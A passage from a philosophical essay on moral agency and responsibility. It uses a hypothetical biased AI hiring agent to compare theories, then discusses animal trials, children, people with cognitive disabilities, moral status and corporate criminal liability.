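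This change of subject helps Herbert's company. The managers don't need a theory of intentionality to decide whether applicants may question the hiring agent, whether it must record its grounds or who will correct its mistakes. But they will soon have to return to the old questions about what the agent is capable of. Whether April should be able to blame it depends partly on whether blame could make any difference to it, and whether it should have to justify itself depends on whether its justifications have anything to do with what it did. Behdadi and Munthe accept the old arguments here, as considerations for or against including a machine.

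They also suggest that, when in doubt, it is better to treat something that isn't a moral agent as one than to exclude something that is. Similar caution is sensible towards beings that might be able to suffer, since unnecessary kindness to a machine usually does little harm. It is riskier when deciding what counts as a moral agent, because if a company mistakenly counts its software among the wrongdoers, the people who built, bought and supervised it may receive less of the blame they deserve.

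Behdadi and Munthe warn that any test for moral agency strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans whom nobody wants to exclude, while a looser test may admit machines without good reason. They call this the demarcation problem and leave it unsolved.

### How the candidates fare

| Account | Herbert | Scoring sheet | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Yes. His own beliefs and aims lead him to reject April. | No. It has no beliefs or aims. | Not for Johnson, who thinks it cannot form intentions. Undecided if beliefs and desires are whatever plays the right role in behaviour. |
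| Functionalist view | Yes. He interacts, acts unprompted and learns. | No. It adds up what someone enters and never changes. | Probably. It interacts, takes steps unprompted and adjusts to the results. |
| Capacities without consciousness | Yes. He can recognise, weigh and explain moral reasons. | No. It has no moral concepts. | Undecided. It uses moral words well, but may not respond steadily to moral reasons. |
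| Capacities with consciousness | Yes. He also knows what it is like to suffer. | No. It feels nothing. | No, if it feels nothing. |
| Practices that demand reliable conduct | Yes. He can keep to the norms of his job. | No. It cannot apply a norm to a case its author didn't foresee. | Yes, if it reliably keeps to the norms of its role. |
| Practices that demand guilt and amends | Yes. He can regret a wrong and try to put it right. | No. Nobody can address it. | No, if its apologies express no guilt. |
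| Normative approach | Applicants should be able to blame him and hear his reply. | The company should check and repair it. | Applicants should be able to question it, but people should answer for what it does. |

Herbert passes every test of moral agency, although he probably has an excuse for discriminating against April. The scoring sheet fails all of them. The accounts disagree only about the hiring agent, partly because they use different criteria. There is more reason to count it as a moral agent if what matters most is what it can do than if it must be able to feel remorse.

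### What a language model would have to show

Semler says little about existing systems. She says that young children, cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents, and that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. She also says that some AI systems can already use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but does not accept that this alone shows they possess those concepts. The hiring agent can do more than a simple chatbot, which raises the question of what evidence would show whether it is a moral agent on her account.

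Fluent moral talk is poor evidence that a model is a moral agent, because the model learned from text in which people discuss right and wrong. It may repeat what people usually say about discrimination and still discriminate. Changing the facts and observing what the hiring agent does would be more informative, since Semler requires that a moral agent would decide differently if the moral reasons were different.

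Suppose testers prepare 100 pairs of applications that differ in something that ought to matter, such as whether a reference is genuine, and another 100 pairs that differ only in something that ought not to matter, such as a postcode or the order of two paragraphs. System A changes its recommendation in 90 of the first set and 60 of the second, while System B does so in 70 of the first and 5 of the second. System A would do better on a test of relevant differences alone, but 40% of its changes (60 of 150) had no good reason behind them, compared with about 7% (5 of 75) for System B.

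Even System B might be following a good rulebook. One could use Hills's list to test for understanding by explaining to the hiring agent why penalising April's postcode was wrong, then seeing whether it objects without prompting to the deduction for gaps in employment. The second case would have to be new to the agent, since a model that had read a discussion of employment gaps could repeat it.

A fluent explanation can misdescribe how a system reached its recommendation, so testers would also have to compare the hiring agent's explanations with its decisions. If the agent's stated reason for rejecting April is her lack of experience, it should recommend her when the testers add five years of experience to her CV. If it rejects her again and the stated reason is now her lack of languages, April has learned very little from its explanations.

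Success on these tests would count in favour of agency on Semler's account and perhaps on Gogoshin's. It would not persuade Véliz, because none of the tests detects feeling. The results would also apply only to the version of the model tested, so the company would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

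## Whether being responsible is enough to be a moral agent

Testing a hiring agent for moral understanding takes a lot of work, and philosophers would still dispute the results. It might be quicker to start from the other end. People already hold many things responsible, so perhaps anything they rightly hold responsible must be a moral agent. The argument would go like this:

1. People rightly hold X responsible for an outcome.
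2. People can rightly hold only moral agents responsible.
3. Therefore X is a moral agent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "responsible" means the same thing throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role responsibility and causality, so it is easy to change the word's meaning without noticing.

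Suppose a law required every hiring agent to have its own insurance fund to compensate applicants who suffered discrimination. April wins a claim. The vendor then argues that a court has found the hiring agent responsible, that only moral agents can be responsible, and that April should therefore blame the agent rather than the vendor. But the court found only that the fund had to pay. The vendor's argument equivocates, using "responsible" to mean "liable" in the first premise and "blameworthy" in the second.

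### Responsibility as blame

If "responsible" means accountable, it is plausible that people can rightly hold only moral agents responsible. Blaming someone involves making a demand of her, and there is little point in making a demand of something that could never understand or meet it. Some writers build this connection into their definitions. *When is any agent a moral agent?* defines moral agency as the context in which it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible for her actions and their consequences. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* also treats accountability as part of the meaning of "moral agency".

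Under these definitions, the argument is sound whenever people rightly blame X, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether X is a moral agent. According to Himma, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. If A injects B with a drug that makes B helplessly angry, B does not freely choose what he does next. Knowing right from wrong requires abilities much like those Semler lists, such as having moral concepts and seeing which facts make a moral principle relevant.

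To show that April rightly blames the hiring agent, one would have to show that it has all these abilities. But anyone who had shown this would already know that it was a moral agent, and would learn nothing new from the argument. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) similarly lists the capacities of an agent as one condition of moral responsibility, alongside causal contribution, control and knowledge.

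The argument can still help someone who relies on another person's judgement. If a trustworthy colleague tells April that Herbert is to blame for something, she can infer that he is a moral agent without examining him herself. But this works only because her colleague has some idea of what Herbert is capable of.

Nailer uses the link between responsibility and agency more helpfully. It starts with the conditions that theories set for responsibility and works out which abilities they imply. For example, if people are responsible only for what they control, a moral agent must be able to control its actions. Investigators then know which abilities to look for in the hiring agent, but they still have to find out whether it has them.

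### Liability without fault

Strict liability, which requires no fault, can apply to dogs as well as cars. In many places, a dog's owner must compensate a postman bitten by her dog, even if the dog had always been gentle and she had taken care to shut it in. The postman does not have to prove carelessness, and the person who chose to keep a dog bears the cost.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for what another has done. Suppose a 14-year-old throws a stone through a neighbour's window, and the law requires his mother to pay. If she has to pay however well she supervised him, her liability is strict as well as vicarious. A dog owner's liability for what the dog does is not vicarious, because the dog has not committed a legal wrong that the owner could be responsible for.

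A law can establish whom a victim may claim from without establishing whether that person did anything wrong. For example, if a car damages a fence while the registered keeper's brother is driving, the law may let the fence's owner claim from the keeper because her name is easy to find. The keeper may then try to recover the money from her brother.

The dog's owner, the mother and the keeper are all moral agents, but their liability doesn't show that they are. Suppose the dog's owner dies and leaves the dog and a house to her two-year-old niece. If the rule is that the owner pays, the girl's guardian could have to compensate the next injured postman out of her inheritance. Nobody would infer that inheriting the dog had made her a moral agent. This kind of liability rule can apply to anyone with property, whether or not they can understand a reproach.

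Role responsibility does not prove moral agency either, at least if a role is just a job to do. A sheepdog is responsible for keeping the flock together, and April's ranking system is responsible for putting the applications in order. Perhaps these are not real duties, because only a being that understands a duty can have one. In that case, giving the sheepdog a job is not enough to show that it has duties, and we would also need to know what it understands.

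People can also be morally responsible for harm that something else does. In one of Porter's imagined cases, a care home uses adaptive robots to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter argues that such harm is attributable both to the people at the care home who delegate the task to the robot and to those who design the robot and approve it for the task, even if none of them foresaw the harm. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk. Porter's argument does not require the robot to be a moral agent, and Porter doesn't think any existing system is one.

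### The medieval trials of animals

Strict liability is an easy case because it makes people pay without accusing them of doing wrong. Medieval courts went further and treated some animals as wrongdoers. In 1386 a court at Falaise, in France, convicted a pig of murdering an infant. According to *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013), the executioners dressed the pig in a waistcoat, gloves, drawers and a human mask before hanging it. *Animal Trials*, in the London Review of Books, reports that pigs made up more than half of recorded animal executions because so many roamed medieval towns, and that their most common offence was killing infants.

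*Pigs Might Try* describes another trial, in which a sow and her piglets were accused of killing a boy. After hearing at least nine witnesses, the judge decided that the owner, Bailly, should have watched his animals much more carefully, but that the pigs were responsible for the death. He condemned the sow but spared the piglets because no direct evidence showed that they had taken part.

The judge listened to testimony, distinguished between the accused and insisted on proof, much as a judge does with human defendants. If treating something as a wrongdoer made it responsible, the sow would have been responsible for the boy's death, and so a moral agent. Hardly anyone today would accept this. The sow caused the death, but there is no reason to think that she had the concept of wrongness, let alone that she could apply it to what she was doing, and the trial could not give her that concept.

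The judge held the pigs responsible, although he thought Bailly had been careless. The vendor in April's case would welcome a similar verdict on its hiring agent.

It is hard to know how far people at these trials believed the animals were guilty. *Medieval Animal Trials* suggests that people credited animals with human rationality and morality because their culture was full of stories and pictures of animals behaving like humans. Gins proposes that Christian communities used the trials to reflect on the natural order, which the killing seemed to have breached, and to illustrate norms about what it means to be human. The first explanation implies that people were mistaken about what pigs can understand, while Gins's implies that a trial could serve its purpose whether or not the pig understood anything. Either way, the verdict gives us no reason to think the pig was a moral agent.

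*Bugs and Beasts Before the Law* (Humphrey, 2011) describes how some villagers near Malacca, in Malaysia, beat a dog to death in March 1986 because they believed it was one of a gang of thieves who could turn themselves into animals. If they had been right, it would have made sense to blame the thief, though not to kill him. But their anger depended on their belief that the dog was a thief, which was false even though the whole village sincerely held it.

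### Whether fitting blame depends on capacities

A practice-based theorist can agree that the sow was not responsible, because only fitting practices of blame and reply count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* similarly rephrases the question of when someone is morally responsible as when praise or blame would be appropriate, though it acknowledges that this might be contentious. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what makes blame fitting.

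Perhaps blame is fitting if it has good effects. Behdadi and Munthe discuss writers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and Bernd Carsten Stahl, who hold that an artificial entity can be responsible without being a moral agent, because calling it responsible serves certain social goals. If these writers are right, the argument from responsibility to agency fails even if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, because some things that people rightly hold responsible are not moral agents.

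But good effects do not seem to be enough. Suppose that publicly executing pigs frightened owners into fencing in their animals and saved ten children a year. The town would have a reason to continue if nothing gentler worked, but the sow would still not be a murderer. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, on this approach, people should also hold responsible some humans they would otherwise exempt. Even if blaming an infant made her neighbours kinder to each other, it would be absurd to say that she had done wrong.

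A practice-based theorist could also judge a practice by its own standards. The judge who spared the piglets evidently thought that a defendant had to have done the deed. People who blame each other usually also accept that a culprit had to be able to understand what she was doing. If a court excused a man who killed someone in a delirium, on the grounds that he had no idea what he was doing, it would have the same reason to excuse the sow. The theorist can make this criticism without first having a complete theory of moral agency.

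However, the criticism still relies on capacities, because it depends on what the sow can understand. The practice may explain why understanding matters, but it cannot supply that understanding, just as giving someone a driving licence does not improve her eyesight.

Practice-based and capacity theorists may therefore reach the same verdict on the sow for different reasons. Their disagreement could matter more for the hiring agent. If people gradually stopped expecting remorse from those they blame, a practice-based theorist might say that a machine without feelings had become a moral agent. A theorist who thinks moral agency requires feeling would say that people had lowered their standards.

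### Agency without responsibility

Some philosophers also reject the converse claim that people can rightly hold every moral agent responsible. Behdadi and Munthe discuss a 2007 article by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. The article argues that a machine could do the right thing in a moral dilemma, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without the free will or intentions needed for moral responsibility. On this view, the hiring agent could treat April rightly or wrongly without deserving praise or blame.

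In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) don't even require a justification. They separate whether something performs good or evil actions from whether it is responsible for them. They think animals and organisations can be moral agents in this sense. A dog that wakes a family when their house is on fire might be an example, even if it is only barking at the smoke.

Behdadi and Munthe list Kenneth Himma among those who think that consciousness may be necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency. But elsewhere in the same article, they place him among those who closely connect agency and blame. The second placement fits his own abstract better, since Himma describes accountability as central to the meaning of "moral agency" and thinks it reasonable to suppose that the capacities moral agency requires presuppose consciousness.

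A common objection to separating agency from responsibility is that it takes the meaning out of the word "moral". Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold for a ranking system is an error rate of 10%. The system in the earlier example misjudged 100 of 1,000 applicants, so it would be morally good, even though it misjudged 30 of the 50 Black women. If the threshold applied to each group separately, the same system would be evil, because its error rate for Black women was 60%. The system's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the moral judgement lies in the choice of threshold, which people have to make. An engineer could describe everything else without the word "moral", by saying whether the system was within its limits.

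A biased ranking matters morally in a way that a slow printer does not, as Floridi and Sanders could point out in reply, but it matters because of what happens to April. A flood can also do morally important harm. Their conditions for agency exclude the flood because it does not adapt as a learning system does, but those conditions concern what makes something an agent. Calling an agent "moral" seems to add only that its actions can have good or bad effects.

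Behdadi and Munthe note that people normally think a moral agent who is the source of a wrongful action has done wrong. Without this connection, we cannot even state the view that moral agents who do wrong can deserve blame for it, because a definition has ruled it out. They see an advantage in recognising that the harm an advanced machine does may be more than a misfortune or a technical error. But April can recognise that without calling the machine a moral agent, for example by calling the ranking unjust and asking who should have prevented it.

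Semler also calls a moral agent a source of moral action, but requires it to be a *genuine* source, which roughly means that it can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The barking dog is a source of good in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but not in Semler's.

There may still be a less trivial kind of agency without responsibility. Semler notes that definitions of "moral agent" include several features that a being could have separately, such as having moral obligations, acting competently in moral matters, and being open to praise and blame. The zombie in Herbert's job might be an example, since it corrects an unfair ranking for a moral reason but feels no remorse. Someone who thinks that accountability requires remorse could say that nobody could fittingly blame the zombie, but still call it a moral agent because of its reasons as well as its effects.

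### Having moral agency and exercising it

Semler distinguishes between having the capacity for moral agency and exercising it in a particular action. Even if Herbert clearly has this capacity, he may not use it to consider whether April deserves the post when her name appears on his screen.

A notary who certifies a contract is responsible for checking who signed it, but certifying the signature does not mean she agrees with the terms. Similarly, when Herbert approves the rejection because he trusts the system, he judges that its ranking is reliable enough to follow, but he may not have judged whether April would be a good manager. If she asks him why another applicant was better and he can only point to the ranking, the company does not give him a better answer by naming him as the responsible person.

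If Herbert instead reads both applications and concludes that the other applicant was better, for reasons he would be willing to defend, then the judgement is his own, even though the company's records may look the same.

Even when Herbert merely defers to the system, he exercises agency by deciding to trust it, and his reasons may be good or bad.

April can also blame Herbert for failing to exercise his agency. If he had time to think and a good reason to doubt the ranking, he could not defend himself by saying that he had made no judgement about her. Nobody could make the same complaint about the scoring sheet, because it cannot judge anyone.

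## Infants, children and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Neither a newborn baby nor a scoring sheet can judge April's application, but only the baby can be wronged. The baby has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls moral status, which means that the baby or its interests matter to some degree for the baby's own sake. Most accounts of moral agency exclude babies but differ on what babies lack.

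### The toddler and the cup

On the standard view, a newborn has no beliefs and desires that amount to a reason to act. If it kicks over a glass, the kick merely happens, like Herbert's sneeze. On Semler's account, it also lacks moral concepts, so it cannot understand moral reasons or respond to them. On practice-based accounts, it cannot keep to a norm or take up blame, and scolding it for crying will only frighten it. Babies do feel pain and comfort, so anyone who agrees with Véliz that moral agents must be able to feel needs a further requirement to explain why babies are not moral agents.

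Only the functionalist view seems to imply that a baby is a moral agent, though not one that anybody should blame. A baby responds to the people around it, starts crying without being prompted, and learns that crying brings someone, so it seems to satisfy all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

Toddlers are a problem for the standard view as well. Suppose an 18-month-old pushes her father's cup off the table. She wants to hear it smash and believes that a push will do it, this desire and belief cause her to move her arm, and her father loses something he treasured. That seems to be all Johnson's conditions require. Johnson could reply that the toddler isn't free, but nobody made her do it and she might have pushed the spoon instead. If Herbert has a kind of freedom that she lacks, it is probably the freedom to act for moral reasons, and that is a further condition.

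*Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability* (Murphy and Washington, 2022) makes a similar point about a dog that sits and begs because she wants some cheese. If agency is just the ability to act intentionally, it may extend to any organism that acts with a purpose. Moral agency also requires the ability to appreciate considerations about what one ought to do. The toddler would need at least some idea that the cup belongs to her father and that breaking it is bad for him.

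She might glance at him and grin before she pushes it. This shows she has learned that he will object, but a cat may also wait until the kitchen is empty before it jumps on the table. It would be more telling if she stopped because he looked sad, when she had no reason to fear that he would be angry.

### Growing into responsibility

Children acquire these abilities gradually. In *Are Children Moral Agents?*, Cabezas argues that young children are moral agents, not merely moral patients or future agents. Cabezas leaves out babies and toddlers, whose abilities are too immature to cause much debate, and adolescents, whose abilities are much more developed. For Cabezas, a moral agent can understand and reason with terms such as "unjust", sees herself as the same person over time, acts autonomously and can give reasons for her decisions.

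Some of what moral agency requires develops very early. In a 2007 experiment, researchers asked children of 16 and 21 months to push a shopping cart to their mothers. The children had to step on a mat to push it, but their weight on the mat stopped the cart from moving. The older children were significantly better at solving this problem, but there was no similar age difference when a heavy weight was the obstacle. Regardless of age, children who did well on the mat problem also tended to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers concluded that children become aware of themselves as objects during their second year. A child could hardly think "I broke it" without this awareness, though it is not yet moral understanding.

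Cabezas also cites research on moral judgement itself. Children as young as three consider someone who breaks a rule on purpose naughtier than someone who breaks it by accident. From four, they begin to match the punishment to the offence, and five-year-olds partly justify their verdicts with moral reasons. Children usually understand the link between morality and emotions only between seven and 11. Among preschoolers, those whose classmates rejected them and who had no stable friends were slower to learn the difference between a lie and a mistake, possibly because they had fewer chances to argue about such things.

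Cabezas thinks that if children make moral judgements, they must be moral agents. But a moral agent has to be able to act on moral reasons as well as recognise them, and a child may know that a character in a story was naughty and still be unable to stop herself from doing the same thing ten minutes later. Cabezas also argues that threats and emotional manipulation would not work on children who were unresponsive to reasons. But threats also work on dogs, so the fact that they work on children shows that children respond to some reasons, but not that they respond to moral ones.

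What children say when something has gone wrong is better evidence. Cabezas points out that a child who argues that the broken cup was not her fault must have some idea of what a fault is. A child who says "It wasn't me" may only be trying to stay out of trouble, but "I didn't mean to" takes more understanding, because she admits breaking the cup and expects her lack of intent to count in her favour. Strawson used much the same words to illustrate an excuse. Only a moral agent can have an excuse, so a child who sensibly offers one is no longer wholly exempt from moral responsibility.

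Semler doesn't count young children as moral agents, but part of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Cabezas requires only a sufficient minimum and allows for different levels of agency above it. A child can also reach that minimum for some wrongs before others. A six-year-old who shuts a classmate out of a game to make her cry can probably see why that is wrong. If the same child repeats an insult she heard at home about the classmate's religion, she may have no idea what it means.

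When a child insults a classmate without understanding what is wrong with the insult, her ignorance could be an excuse or an exemption. If a five-minute explanation would show her, she merely lacked information and has an excuse. If she can't yet follow the explanation, she is exempt from blame for that kind of wrong, but she can still be blamed for making her classmate cry.

Parents often blame children a little before the children can fully understand it. A mother may tell a two-year-old who has bitten his brother, "That was unkind", hoping he will learn what unkindness is. Daphne Brandenburg describes a similar "nurturing stance" towards some adults in psychiatric care. She was responding to Hannah Pickard, who had noticed that clinicians often hold patients with personality disorders responsible for harming others, but without anger. As Murphy and Washington explain, Brandenburg thinks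 that carers hold such patients to account to help them develop capacities they have only imperfectly, and don't blame them because the patients don't deserve it. Murphy and Washington add that it would be wrong to treat these adults as children. But the idea fits the two-year-old well. His mother makes a real demand of him, and it has a point because he may soon be able to meet it. She would misunderstand him if she resented him as she would an adult who bit someone.

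The criminal law can't be so flexible. The age of criminal responsibility has long been 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany. Moving from Berlin to London doesn't give a 12-year-old new moral concepts, so the two ages can't both mark the point at which children become moral agents, and probably neither does. Legislators also have to consider how a trial affects a child and how reliably a court could assess each one. Until 1998, English courts presumed that a child between 10 and 13 did not know that the act was seriously wrong unless the prosecution proved otherwise. That rule suited gradual development better than a fixed age does, but it relied on courts to determine what each child had understood.

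### Degrees and domains

Philosophers often mention people with cognitive disabilities together with infants, which hides how much these people differ from one another. The traditional threshold for intellectual disability is an IQ two standard deviations below the mean, and about one person in 40 falls below it. The diagnosis also depends on how well someone looks after herself and copes with social life. Timpe (2018), in *Agency and Disability*, treats agency as depending on a range of capacities, each of which is affected by some disabilities. A disability may therefore limit one part of a person's agency and leave the rest intact.

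Murphy and Washington conclude from this variety that responsibility depends on what a particular person can do in a particular situation. They accept that a psychosis or cognitive disability may be so severe that others should exempt the person altogether, but they deny that a diagnosis shows this. A man with a moderate cognitive disability may understand why he should turn up for work on time but not appreciate the reasons for other actions. Someone with depression may be unable to see reasons that she will see again when the episode has passed. Someone with a delusion about one subject may reason normally about everything else. Some people can act as agents only if others adapt the surroundings to their needs.

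In doubtful cases, Murphy and Washington think it is much worse to overlook a moral agent than to see one where there is none. This view makes more sense for human beings than for software, because a person wrongly dismissed as a non-agent loses something herself.

Shoemaker distinguishes between kinds of responsibility, so a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. As Murphy and Washington summarize his 2009 discussion, adults with mild intellectual disabilities are open to "emotional address", meaning that others can make them see that they have hurt someone or crossed a moral line. Others may therefore hold them accountable. But their actions may not be attributable to them, because he thinks attributability requires a grasp of moral concepts that they may lack.

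Murphy and Washington object that some injuries are hard to understand without subtle concepts. A man who reveals something a colleague told him in confidence might see that he has made her cry but be unable to work out why. It seems unjust to hold him accountable for hurting her, even though he is sorry that she is crying. But he may be fully accountable for hitting someone, since he needs no subtle concept to see why that is wrong.

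Shoemaker's view that these adults lack attributability in particular is also surprising. In Watson's original sense, an action is attributable to someone if it shows what she values. If a woman with a mild intellectual disability saves a seat every day for a lonely colleague, her kindness is surely her own, whether or not she could define kindness. Shoemaker's view is plausible only if attributability requires more reflection than her kindness does.

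Exempting people from moral responsibility protects them from unfair blame. But Shoemaker, in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, says that it can also exclude them from the interpersonal life in which they would receive important human goods, and that it then looks like discrimination. A man whom nobody reproaches may also find that nobody relies on him, forgives him or asks him to apologize.

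### Disabled people as test cases

Some disabled philosophers object to the way this debate treats them. In *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies*, a draft entry from August 2025, Ciurria complains that philosophers use disabled people as test cases and seldom ask them about their own agency. Theorists argue about whether to resent or pity these "impaired agents", and whether to punish or treat them. Ciurria thinks both sides regard disabled people as defective, and that both can end up justifying their confinement in a prison or clinic. Strawson, for example, wrote of treating and managing people outside the moral community at a time when accepted treatments included lobotomy and forced sterilisation.

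Ciurria cites the philosopher Sofia Jeppsson, who sometimes hallucinates that demons are chasing her. Even then, she has to decide whether to run, call a friend or reconsider what she believes. She finds she can't see herself as a broken machine for long. Her testimony is important evidence about exemption from responsibility, because an observer might notice only the hallucination and not the choices she makes during it. Her experience is a good reason not to infer incapacity from her diagnosis, though it doesn't show what everyone with that diagnosis can do.

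Ciurria takes another example from August Gorman, in which a woman with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) gets distracted and arrives late for dinner with a friend. Blaming her seems harsh, and pitying her condescending. Gorman suggests that neither is appropriate, because the usual rule about punctuality may not apply to her in the same way. This is convincing if her friend has waited ten minutes at a warm table, but if he has stood in the rain for an hour, he can reasonably complain, and might ask her to set an alarm next time. Complaining, unlike pitying her, would treat her as someone who can listen and reply.

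The objection is strongest when philosophers invent a disabled person and stipulate what she cannot understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* openly relies on such a stipulation. It defines "radical" cognitive disabilities as those that limit or prevent the development of attributes that many philosophers consider essential to full moral status, such as self-consciousness, and does not assume that any actual person has one. Eva Kittay, a philosopher with a cognitively disabled daughter, sees no reason to assume that anyone does. Jeff McMahan replies that some human beings very probably stop developing before they acquire these attributes. Even if he is right, identifying them can be extremely hard, because tests may miss unusual and non-verbal kinds of understanding.

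Ciurria's criticism does not show that exemption is always wrong. If someone could not understand a complaint however patiently others explained it, blaming her would only distress her. Some people also cannot describe their own agency in words, so others may have to learn about it from people who know them well.

Ciurria also favours accounts on which responsibility belongs to relationships rather than to individual capacities. For example, Kyle Whyte describes Indigenous communities that care for salmon habitat and are grateful for the food the salmon provide. Such a relationship may well create duties for the people in it. But a community could not fittingly blame the salmon for a poor season, and the obvious explanation is that salmon can't understand what anyone expects of them.

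### Mattering without being an agent

Exempting someone from blame would be much more serious if it also meant that she mattered less. On some theories of moral status, a being can make moral claims on others only if others can make moral claims on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement would exclude infants, young children and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. The requirement seems hard to justify, because hurting a baby is wrong due to what it does to the baby, who suffers just as much despite being unable to reproach anyone. But philosophers disagree about why human beings who are not moral agents have moral status, and how high that status is.

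McMahan argues in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that how people ought to treat a being depends largely on its psychological capacities, and that human beings with the most severe congenital cognitive impairments do not differ in this respect from animals with comparable abilities. He apologises for the pain this will cause relatives, and says that none of his claims apply to people with mild or moderate impairments. He thinks the only reasonable response is to accept that the constraints on how people may treat animals are much stronger than traditionally supposed, and that the constraints on how they may treat these human beings are in some respects weaker.

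McMahan thinks relationships matter as well as capacities. Parents and siblings have special reasons to care for a severely impaired relative, and everyone else has to respect their commitment, so there are reasons to protect her that do not apply to most animals. He doubts that belonging to the same species adds much, because he considers it a remote biological relation, more like sharing a race than being someone's brother. On his view, someone who could never be a moral agent still matters, and others can wrong her. But her status may be lower than other people's. She would also lose part of her protection if her relatives died or abandoned her, even though she would need it most then.

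Kittay rejects the comparison with animals. Murphy and Washington report that she points to traits such as a response to music and a capacity for grief, which let even a severely disabled human being relate to other people very differently from the way a dog does. She has also proposed the capacity to give and receive love as a basis for moral status. Murphy and Washington are inclined to agree with her, and suspect that philosophers overrate intellect because they make their living by thinking.

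Dogs also seem to love and grieve, while a few human beings may be unable to do either, so if Kittay's view rests on these capacities, it may include some animals and exclude some people. *The Value of Relationships*, a 2025 post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, avoids this problem by grounding moral status in relationships rather than in individual attributes or species. But someone whom everyone has abandoned would then seem to have no moral status, unless being human is enough to relate her to the rest of us.

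Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) combine capacities with relationships in their account of moral status. They argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar cognitive abilities because someone can rear the baby as a person, and this relationship changes what the baby's activities are. Suppose a father gives his daughter a spoon while he cooks, and she stirs an empty bowl. She can't cook, but with his guidance her stirring is an imperfect first version of cooking. A dog that pushed the same bowl around would only be playing with it. They argue that the capacity to take part in such activities has the same type of value as the intellectual and emotional abilities that give adults their high status.

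A baby needs only the capacity for such a relationship, so an abandoned baby keeps her status. Tannenbaum and Jaworska try to extend the account to people with severe cognitive impairments, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it still leaves out those who could never model the activities of a typical person in any form.

Timmerman and Fischer reject the person-rearing account in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status* (2019). They argue that it needs a theory of what it is for a being to flourish, which could rely on what is normal for the being's species or on the being's own potential. If the theory relies on species, one can ask again why species should matter so much. If it relies on potential, it may exclude the people with the least potential.

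The Stanford encyclopedia also suggests presuming that every human being has full moral status. People easily underestimate what someone with a cognitive disability can understand, and the harm to her if they are wrong is terrible. Acting on the presumption can also help people develop the capacities in question. Relatives and professionals report that the more time they spend with people who at first seemed unable to communicate, the more they notice about their interests and moods, and those people develop further when others talk to them and expect a response. The encyclopedia concedes that this reasoning can seem grudging, since a perfect test of capacities might one day remove part of the justification, but without such a test it is hard to find a better guide.

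### Infants, software and Herbert

Behdadi and Munthe worry that a strict test of moral agency would exclude some human beings along with machines. This is less alarming if the test doesn't decide whom others can wrong. An infant fails it, as a scoring sheet does, but loses none of her protection. The exclusion remains a serious problem for adults near the threshold, because being excluded from accountability disadvantages them in the ways Shoemaker describes.

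Suppose that April had ranked low because a colleague's two-year-old changed a 7 to a 1 on the keyboard. April could not blame the child or the scoring system, and in both cases she would ask who should have been more careful. But a manager who slapped the child would wrong her, whereas the company could delete the scoring system without wronging it. It also makes sense to start telling the child why she should leave other people's things alone, since she will probably come to understand it. An engineer who corrects the scoring system has no reason to explain the correction to it. If a more advanced hiring system could suffer, people could wrong it too, whether or not it was a moral agent.

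Herbert has an excuse rather than an exemption because, unlike the child and the software, he would have understood what was wrong with April's rank if the vendor had spent five minutes explaining it.

The difference affects what April can expect of Herbert now. In an example that Murphy and Washington discuss, Jane says something cruel to a colleague while her anxiety disorder overwhelms her. If she couldn't help it, she has an excuse, but she is still a moral agent and, unlike a baby, ought to apologise once she has regained control. Herbert likewise still owes April a response. If the company told April that he "only presses the button", it would be claiming an exemption he doesn't need, and he would have good reason to feel insulted.

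## Corporations held liable

April may see little point in arguing with Herbert and sue his company instead. A court can order the company to compensate her, and in many countries it can also convict a company of a crime. A conviction sounds much more like blame than an order to pay does, but the law provides several ways to convict a company, and none of them requires a court to decide whether the company is a moral agent.

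### How a company becomes guilty

Suppose knowingly using a biased hiring system were a crime, and Herbert, unlike in the original story, knew about the bias and kept quiet because the system saved his department money. Whether his company would also be guilty depends on the country and the kind of offence.

Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of her work and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had given illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. Under this rule, Herbert's guilt makes the company guilty, even if it had told its managers never to discriminate.

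English courts traditionally held that a company committed a crime requiring knowledge or intent only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had that knowledge or intent. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was too junior to count as Tesco, and Herbert would probably be too junior too. The rule favoured large companies, whose directors seldom do the work themselves. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990 because they could not show the necessary fault in any one person senior enough to count as the company. Parliament has since relaxed the rule. Since April 2008 a company has been guilty of manslaughter if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure.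 A 2023 law made companies guilty of fraud and other economic crimes that senior managers commit within their authority.

A company can also be guilty of failing to prevent a crime. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. Under a similar law on hiring, the verdict would depend on whether Herbert's company had tested the system and given its managers a way to report problems.

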